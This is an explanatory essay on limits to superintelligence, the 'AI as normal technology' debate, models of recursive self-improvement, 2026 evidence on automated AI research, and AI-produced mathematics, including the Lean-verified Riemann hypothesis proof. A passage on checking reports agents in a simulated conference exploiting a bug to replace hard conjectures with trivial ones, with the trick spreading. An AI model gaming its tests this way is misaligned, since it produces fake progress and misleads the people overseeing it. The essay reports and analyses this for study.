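Physical processes also take time. An AI system might design a bridge in a second, but the concrete would still take weeks to harden. Some logically possible arrangements of matter would need more space or energy than anyone has. Experiments on organisms, economies and the weather have to run in real time when no simulation is precise enough to replace them. A better researcher could pick a more promising drug for a five-year trial, or test twenty drugs in parallel, but would still have to wait five years to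 measure five-year survival. These delays limit the pace of discovery more than the level a system could eventually reach.

Incomplete observation is a different kind of limit, because waiting doesn't remove it. Suppose that the errors in a weather forecast double every day. An initial error e₀ grows to e₀ × 2^t after t days. If the forecast stops being useful once the error reaches some tolerance E, its useful range in days is

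T = log₂(E / e₀)

Measurements a thousand times more precise divide e₀ by 1,000, which adds log₂(1,000), or about ten days. Adding another ten days requires another thousandfold improvement, and adding sixty days in total would require instruments about a billion billion times more precise. In the real atmosphere, the gains are probably smaller, since small disturbances grow faster than large ones.

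The forecaster's intelligence does not appear in the formula. A cleverer forecaster could correct a faulty model, get a better estimate of today's weather from the same instruments, or choose better places for new ones. These improvements would bring a forecast closer to the limit or reduce e₀, but the errors would still double every day. Ability may matter more where a system can act as well as predict. For example, most people can learn to keep a broom upright on their palm with a little practice, even though nobody can predict which way it would fall if left balanced on its end.

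Computational complexity theory seems to set firmer limits. It classifies problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with their size. For some important problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, no known method is fast in every case. Twenty cities already allow about 6 × 10^16 different routes, and each added city multiplies that number. This growth does not prove that the best route through thousands of cities will always be out of reach.

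Results showing that a problem is computationally hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, so they don't imply that machines must stay near human ability. The hardest instances may be rare or artificial, and a nearly perfect answer is often good enough. Programs have found provably shortest routes through more than 80,000 points by exploiting structure in the particular problem to rule out most routes without checking them. Genewein and colleagues use the example of chess. A superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching a game tree too large for any computer. But ordinary chess programs easily beat every human champion without playing perfectly.

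A useful negative result would have to show that a problem is hard to solve exactly and has no good approximate solution in the cases that matter. Genewein and colleagues point out that theorists know much less about approximate solutions than about exact ones. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can get may be to find one and run it.

Cryptography comes closest to an exception, since its designers look for problems that are hard in the typical case. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. If each guess erased a single bit at room temperature, trying them all would take more than a trillion times the energy the Sun will emit in its lifetime. Greater intelligence would not make that search practical. An intelligent attacker might still look for a mathematical shortcut, which nobody has proved impossible, or more likely steal the key from someone who has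 it.

Logic sets the remaining limits. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the halting problem means that no program, however capable, can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. These limits, like the speed of light and the doubling of forecast errors, show that a superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful. But people have no known way around them either, so they give little reason to expect a superintelligence to stay close to the human level. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the limits also don't settle whether it could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

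### Can a system trained on human concepts form new ones?

A ceiling near the human level would be more plausible if it came from the training data. Models learn mainly from what people have written, so they might combine human concepts faster than anyone but never form a concept that people lack. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the abstraction barrier and credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) similarly distinguishes composition, which joins existing units, from inventing new units.

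Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on what people knew before Newton. They find it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

This seems right, but it is a harsh test. Newton and Einstein had measurements of planets and light, and a person with only medieval books would probably not arrive at relativity either. The thought experiment may show only that old texts are not enough without new observations. We also learn little from it about the gap between machines and typical people, since almost no one has founded a branch of physics.

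Lerchner's underlying argument is philosophical. He holds that computation only manipulates symbols, and that an experiencing agent has to connect those symbols to physical reality before they can stand for anything. On this view, a program could never discover a new basic concept on its own. But his primary target is the idea that AI systems could be conscious, as *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a sympathetic discussion, makes clear. To establish a limit on ability, the argument also needs the premise that nothing can form a useful new concept without experience. Someone could agree with Lerchner that a program feels nothing and still expect it to find a new way of classifying proteins that predicts their behaviour better than any human scheme.

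Recent mathematical results test part of the hypothesis. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI has released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems. If most of them are correct, training on human text doesn't confine a model to what people have already worked out. It is harder to tell whether the proofs needed new concepts or only new combinations of old ones.

Margaret Boden, who studied creativity in people and machines, divided it into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing framework, and transformative creativity makes a new framework. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far, including new theorems, mostly in the first two. Even a very hard proof can be exploratory if people posed the problem and defined its terms.

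Some proofs also introduce new concepts. When Évariste Galois worked out which polynomial equations can be solved in terms of roots, he introduced the idea of a group, which mathematicians now use throughout their subject. Better evidence against the barrier would therefore be a definition that first appears in an AI system's proof and that mathematicians then adopt for other problems. That adoption could take years, however many proofs AI systems produce. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports an unverified claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. If the proof is correct and depends on a new concept, it will matter a lot whether Alpöge or Claude came up with it.

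Mathematics also can't test whether a system could form new concepts from raw observations, since a proof doesn't need observations. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more direct test: give an AI system only the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it comes up with general relativity. He thought the AI systems of 2025 would clearly fail. The test would be difficult to run properly, because the text that survives from before the early 1900s is a small fraction of what modern models learn from, and later knowledge could easily leak into the training data.

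Even if the abstraction barrier is real, it might not keep AI as a whole near the human level. Genewein and colleagues suggest that large groups of AI systems could become superintelligent even if the barrier limited each one, and that systems that learn by acting in the world might overcome it. Systems that learn this way would have to test their new concepts by experiment, so the speed of the experiments would limit how fast they could form reliable ones.

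### Is there much room above people with tools?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but doubt that this will leave people far behind. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that comparing a machine with an unaided human brain leaves out most of what makes people capable. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

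This argument has some merit, but part of it is true by construction. A person who can consult an AI system can always copy its answer, so the pair should do at least as well as the system alone, apart from any delay or misguided corrections. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, the human can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The human in such a team contributes nothing, so the team's success is not evidence of human ability. The 2010 cutoff in Genewein and colleagues' definition avoids this problem, as would a test they rejected, of whether people add anything to a system's work.

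Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A mediocre general may have far more power than a brilliant program with no money, no machines and nobody who acts on its advice. They think people can let capabilities grow and still restrict how much power AI systems acquire.

The distinction is sound, but capability can help a system or its users gain power. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is really normal. He accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow effects on jobs but rejected their relative optimism about risks. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the two arguments have different foundations. Their forecast for jobs depends on how slowly organisations adopt new tools. Attackers don't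 have to wait for organisations to adopt them, so the argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that performance on some tasks is limited by "irreducible error", the error that remains because the outcome is partly random. They think people are already close to this limit in forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, so they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people there, particularly teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

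A small calculation shows why this could be true of forecasting. The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything anyone could find out. A perfect forecaster says 70% and expects a Brier score of 0.21. A good team that says 65% expects 0.2125, which is barely worse. Almost all of the score comes from the randomness of the event, which no amount of intelligence can reduce.

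The calculation depends on what anyone could find out, though. A system that used information the team missed might discover that this candidate's chance was really 95%. Its expected score would then be 0.0475, while the team's would be 0.1375. A machine that can read every local newspaper in every language might often have such information.

A small advantage can also be worth a lot when used repeatedly. A gambler with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 even $1 bets expects to finish $200 ahead and has about a 98% chance of making a profit.

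In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where achieving the best possible Brier score brought no advantage, so there is no particular reason to think people have reached the limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant a biological limit. Forecasters improve through training and better data, they said, and the irreducible error falls when, for example, polling improves. They argued that forecasting differs from chess because massive computation gives no decisive advantage, so trained teams with fairly simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information in the data.

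This deals with Alexander's point about evolution, but it doesn't show that the teams extract nearly everything. Forecasting tournaments could answer that question. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. But a fair test has to match what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. It should compare AI with trained human teams that have simple tools, and a test of persuasion must involve getting people to act against their own interests. An AI system that raised more money for charity than professional canvassers would not be enough, because people often give to charity willingly.

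Alexander's larger objection was that AI would begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about what it can't do would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the guide that self-improvement would not remove the obstacles outside the technology. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis may be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

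Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI now leads. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He observes that many software companies already have AI write almost all of their code but still need engineers. His group's studies found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgment in open-ended research, but he sets this evidence aside because the weaknesses could soon disappear, so his argument doesn't depend on AI staying below the human level at any particular task.

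It depends on people remaining part of the process, which he regards as essential for control. He makes an exception for "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI systems build their successors without people. He thinks this could break the balance between people and AI, and that it is a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

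## How fast could AI move from human level to far beyond it?

Nobody knows how long AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it, and plausible estimates range from months to decades. Much of the disagreement concerns the closed loop that Narayanan singled out, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Progress will speed up without further help from people if each improvement brings the next one sooner, but it will slow down if each takes longer than the last. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the loop is getting stronger but can't yet sustain itself.

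I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than any engineer, so it could build a better machine than people could. That machine would be an even better designer, and so on. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that an intelligence explosion may not follow if improvements get harder to find, or if the work has to wait for something other than clever design. Suppose the first machine scores 10 points above people on some scale, its successor adds 5 points, the next adds 2.5, and the gains keep halving. Every machine builds a better one, as Good expected, but none ever scores 20 points above people. Good's argument therefore needs a further premise about how large the improvements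 are and how quickly they arrive.

### Four routes beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, one of which is recursive improvement. The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can help the others.

| Route | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling | Developers train larger models on more data and run more copies of them | How much ability each increase in scale buys |
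| New algorithms | Researchers extend or replace today's way of building models | When breakthroughs will come, and what new obstacles they will bring |
| Collectives of agents | Many human-level systems divide up work, as a company's staff do | How abilities emerge in large groups of agents, which researchers understand poorly |
| Recursive improvement | AI systems help to build better AI systems | Whether progress explodes, fizzles out or does something in between, since no past case exists to fit a forecast to |

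Scaling is the easiest of these to forecast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on computing power grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make the same computing power about three times as effective. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by roughly eleven each year, which they round down to ten. A decade of this growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough to run more copies of each of today's AI systems than there are people on Earth.

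Running more copies of a human-level AI could be enough for superintelligence if the copies worked well together, even if no single copy improved. But effective compute is an input, and we can't infer from its growth alone how fast ability grows. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in compute raises ability by one step a year.

Recursive improvement could make effective compute grow faster. AI systems could write better training code, design better chips, or produce data that later systems learn from. AlphaZero improved by learning from its own data, with no change to its code. It searched through possible moves, learned from the results, and so searched better in the next round. Groups of agents might also specialise and use the resources this saves to run more agents.

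### A model of the feedback loop

Economists use a fairly simple model to work out when such a loop speeds up. Its central quantity is software efficiency, A, which rises as the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls. If a new method halves the requirement, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

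The model has three steps:

1. Research raises efficiency. Let Q be all the research effort so far, and let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when Q doubles once. In suitable units, A = Q^r.
2. Efficiency raises the number of researchers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that better software makes them cheaper to run as well as to train. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so dQ/dt is proportional to A.
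3. Together, these give dA/dt proportional to A^(2 − 1/r).

The result also makes sense without calculus. Each time efficiency doubles, the number of researchers at work doubles, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. At r = 1, the work also doubles, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. At r = 1.2, the work grows only 1.78-fold, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. At r = 0.8, the work grows 2.38-fold, so each doubling takes about 19% more time.

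| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | About 12 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | About 20 months |

A common shortcut is to write dA/dt proportional to A^r. Growth still switches from slowing to accelerating at r = 1, but the ratios become 0.87 at r = 1.2 and 1.15 at r = 0.8, because r has a slightly different meaning here.

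Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Crossing r = 1 changes the long-run pattern of growth but only moderately affects how long those ten doublings take. They take five years if r is 1 and three years if r is 1.2, and an observer might need several doublings to tell the two cases apart.

The starting speed matters as much as r. If full automation suddenly sped up research enough that the first doubling took a week, ten doublings would take about 25 weeks even at r = 0.8. Each doubling would take longer than the last, but most people would still experience the progress as an explosion.

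When r is above 1, the model also implies the absurd result that infinitely many doublings happen in a finite time. At r = 1.2, that time is about nine times the length of the first doubling. This is hyperbolic growth, and its vertical asymptote is the original meaning of a "singularity" in this debate. Real systems run into limits long before that. Genewein and colleagues expect an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off, but they don't know where the levelling would begin.

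Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such singular growth is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. Growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, rapidly approaches zero. If every new generation instead takes three months to train, and efficiency first doubles, then quadruples, then rises 16-fold, growth is faster than exponential, but efficiency is still finite on every date.

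Ord's result makes a literal singularity less plausible, and therefore also an intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it, in which ability goes to infinity in finite time. It is weaker evidence against a very fast transition. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* uses the term for years of progress compressed into months or less, which does not require infinite growth or even an r above 1.

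### How large is r?

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, researchers can estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have roughly tripled each year, which gives r = ln(3) / ln(3) = 1, the boundary between slowing and accelerating.

Other published figures for efficiency growth would move r well away from 1. Keeping the same growth in effort, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect imply the following values:

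| Estimated yearly growth in efficiency | Implied r |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold (training at small scale) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (training at the largest scale) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (whole development process) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (whole development process) | 2.1 |

The five estimates cover different periods and different parts of development, but they range from 0.4 to 2.1, which allows for either quick stagnation or very rapid acceleration. Research effort is also uncertain, because companies publish few of the numbers needed to calculate it. A good measure would combine the number of researchers with the computing power used for experiments and for running AI assistants, weighted by what companies spend on each.

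Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), considers an explosion that comes from software alone, which could be especially rapid because it would not have to wait for new chip factories. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson among the researchers whose historical estimates imply that software progress would not accelerate with a fixed workforce. An explosion is still possible, because in the model the workforce of AI researchers grows whenever the software improves. The acceleration has to come from that growth rather than from the field's accumulated knowledge.

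Applying a historical r to the future is also problematic because people, chips and experiments grew together in the past. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers would rise rapidly while the stock of chips stayed nearly fixed, which has no historical precedent.

### Harder ideas, slow experiments and scarce chips

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the claim of sustained accelerating growth is extraordinary and that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence for it. He also gave reasons to expect a slowdown: good ideas become harder to find, the slowest essential step holds up the rest, physical resources are limited, and large increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in performance.

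Computer chips illustrate his point about ideas. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated in 2020 that sustaining the historical rate of chip improvement took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that training more human researchers is expensive and takes years, but that if effective compute grew tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year.

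This reply shows that the research workforce could grow very quickly, but not that it could grow quickly enough. The value of r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so the argument still depends on whether r is above 1. The tenfold growth rate also includes spending on new chips, which a software-only explosion couldn't rely on.

Thorstad's point about modest gains in performance matters more for how capable AI becomes than for whether the feedback loop runs. In the basic model, the loop can run if better software increases the number of AI researchers, even if they get no cleverer. A thousandfold gain in efficiency could let the same hardware run a thousand times as many human-level researchers. If ability rises by one step for each tenfold increase in compute, the same gain would make a single system only three steps better.

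The need to run experiments is probably the most serious obstacle. Researchers can't judge most ideas for training a model by thought alone, so they have to test them, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, while final training runs used 10%. If a million AI researchers had to share the chips that a few thousand people use now, each could run very few experiments.

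Better judgment could partly make up for this, since good researchers waste fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure how well extra research labour can replace missing computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Eth and Davidson argue that experiments could also speed up, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient.

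Whether they would depends on what kind of improvements researchers find. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that past algorithmic progress mostly helped very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean with a deliberately extreme formula, in which T is training compute and C is ability:

C = min(A, T) × T

As long as A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise ability. Once A exceeds T, ability stays at T² until somebody builds more chips, whatever further algorithms are discovered. An AI system could then design excellent algorithms that nobody has the hardware to use.

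They also offer a more hopeful explanation for Gundlach's finding. Developers expected to have more computing power every year, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for and find other methods. These explanations are hard to tell apart from historical data, because computing power kept growing. It would be informative to hold a research team's chips fixed for a year, add a great deal of AI labour and measure how much its algorithms improved.

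Partial automation also has limits. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that cost to zero, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress is rapid until most of the remaining cost comes from the part that AI can't improve. They think AI will help most where answers are easy to check, as in making code run faster, and less with choosing a model's basic design.

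Checking also becomes harder as AI improves, because a loop that optimises against a faulty test produces systems that are good at passing the test. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers, but they could not punish the ones that cheated. A development process that rewarded such results would produce fake progress, and people might not notice for some time.

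Money could ease some of these constraints. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. This loop is slower because companies have to build data centres and power supplies, and get permission to do so. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

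### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of AI's part in AI research. According to GovAI, the company reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic describes this as the share of work that its model Claude "leads". However, Anthropic made the measurement itself and used its own models to produce the ratings.

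A 26% share would not make research much faster on its own. If AI did that part of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, a project would take 74% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The 26% figure is therefore consistent with Anthropic's finding, in a system card (the safety and capability report for a new model), of no sustained twofold acceleration. The effect could be larger if AI also speeds up the work that people still lead, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking what AI did.

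Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that most existing data come from benchmarks, which may not reflect automation in real companies. Benchmark results are also mixed. In developers' own reports, models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem but rarely succeed at complex debugging.

Other figures from the companies suggest that AI is becoming more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Its 2025 models beat the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI stated in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Companies would hardly devote so much scarce computing power to AI coding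 if they thought it useless, but the figure doesn't show how much progress they got in return.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Historically, a one-point gain has corresponded to roughly 15% more training compute, and they assume that an equivalent improvement in software also adds one point. At r = 1, each one-point gain must therefore make research at least 15% more productive, or the next point will take longer.

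They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero or unclear. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly ninefold gain.

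The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2% to 4% a point. Such estimates can be badly wrong. An earlier METR study, for example, found that AI had made experienced programmers slower.

But the threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of r. If r were 2.1, as the highest estimate of efficiency growth implies, a gain of only about 7% a point would be enough, and the fourfold figure would exceed it. The 9% is also an average, so the effect could be much larger among the latest models. The calculation gives some reason to think that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over this period. It provides little evidence about whether this will still be true in two years, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out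 a change in the near future.

They also think an acceleration would probably start in a narrow set of abilities. AI systems might rapidly get better at optimising code, proving theorems and improving their own training, while progress remained slow in work where good results are hard to recognise. This acceleration could transform AI research without soon producing superintelligence, which would have to outperform humans in almost every domain. It could still spread to other abilities if a narrow system discovered, for example, a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples.

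Many prominent researchers take the possibility of an explosion seriously. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others wrote the September 2026 paper that GovAI summarises. They note that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. They think the evidence, though preliminary, suggests that the loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

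The Greek technology site InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the company employees signed in a personal capacity and cautioned that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. The comparison with millions of researchers is stronger for work that needs only thought than for work that needs experiments, because copying a researcher does not provide more chips to run experiments on.

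Their proposals include auditors embedded in the leading companies and compulsory reports on how much research AI does, how fast its abilities are growing and how companies divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues ask for similar data. Many of the numbers needed to settle this argument already exist in company accounts, but no public figures show, for instance, how much companies spend on running AI for their own research, which affects the strength of the loop.

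### How far forecasts diverge

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level have moved earlier, but they still differ by decades. In a RAND study that language models drafted and people checked, Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in the largest expert survey moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. Prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

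The date AGI arrives doesn't determine how fast AI will improve afterwards. If AGI arrives early and r is low, the transition to superintelligence could take decades. A later arrival could even make the transition faster, because developers would have more chips to run AI researchers on.

Forecasts of speed also vary. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, while superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These estimates are compatible, because a system that builds its successor might take as long as people would.

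The AI Futures Project expects a much faster transition unless governments intervene. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, which would spread its development over perhaps a decade rather than a single year, according to Axios' *First look*. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some experts expected automated research to lead to rapid acceleration, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

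More data may not resolve all of this. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They suggest agreeing in advance on what would change people's minds. For example, they propose that planners who assume slow progress should revise their assumptions once AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's reported 26% is about halfway to that threshold, if both figures measure the same thing.

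## Where is AI already beyond human level?

AI systems already outperform every human at Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins, and in 2026 general models began to solve mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Similar models still do poor work on open-ended research and often fail at long tasks. Researchers call this unevenness jagged capability. No current system meets any of the definitions of superintelligence, although some meet the definition of a narrow superhuman system.

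### Go and protein structure

Go gives the clearest evidence of superhuman ability because people and programs can play each other. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016, and later programs are much stronger.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the molecules. In 2020 it entered a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had recently measured but the organisers had withheld. Its predictions had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, making them about as accurate as some laboratory measurements. No person could do this by hand, so the relevant comparison is with laboratory methods, which can take months.

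Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, so superhuman performance in one domain is weak evidence of general ability. The results of 2026 are more surprising because they come from general models, which can also write code and hold a conversation.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of hard problems that the research group Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems with answers a computer can mark. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

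The two scores come from different versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, after Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But these errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, a perfect system would have scored 58%, so the models of 2025 failed most of the sound problems too.

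The mathematicians who wrote these problems could already solve them as a group, but they work in different fields, and probably no single mathematician could score anywhere near 97.6%. The result is therefore superhuman only when compared with individuals.

Open problems are a harder test, because nobody knows the answers in advance. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. That is about one family for every eleven problems, but this ratio isn't a success rate, because one family may cover several problems and OpenAI may have left out correct but minor solutions.

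Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that most of the results came from one fixed procedure and that each used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A fixed procedure leaves little room for a person to steer each proof. People were more involved in an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model found the arguments, for about $2,000 in total at OpenAI's prices, and people then used the model to turn them into papers.

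Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, but OpenAI released about 50% of the results without full verification, according to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals, which came within 24 hours of the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, and OpenAI also revised 14 others. The withdrawals amount to only 0.4% of the manuscripts, but the true error rate could be much higher because this counts only errors found in the first day. Even if half of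 the manuscripts turned out to be wrong, more than 350 would remain.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The best-checked result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

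Mathematicians extend this function to almost all complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. These other zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula gives this count to within about 1.1 million.

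Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematical definitions and theorems written in Lean.)

The volunteers guarded against several ways in which a false proof might pass:

- The code might prove something slightly different from the Riemann hypothesis. They wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that uses only Mathlib's definitions, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
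- Lean itself might contain a bug. They ran the proof through several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages.
- The code might interfere with the program that checks it. They ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute anything.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled, and its five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel, the core program that checks each logical step, among the checkers that had examined the export, but the Russian technology site ixbt.com wrote that the kernel's recheck of the full export was still running on 22 November. Independent checkers had accepted the whole export by then, so this discrepancy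 hardly affects confidence in the proof.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that an AI model makes statistical guesses, while Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules literally. Having one computer check another's work is therefore less circular than it may seem.

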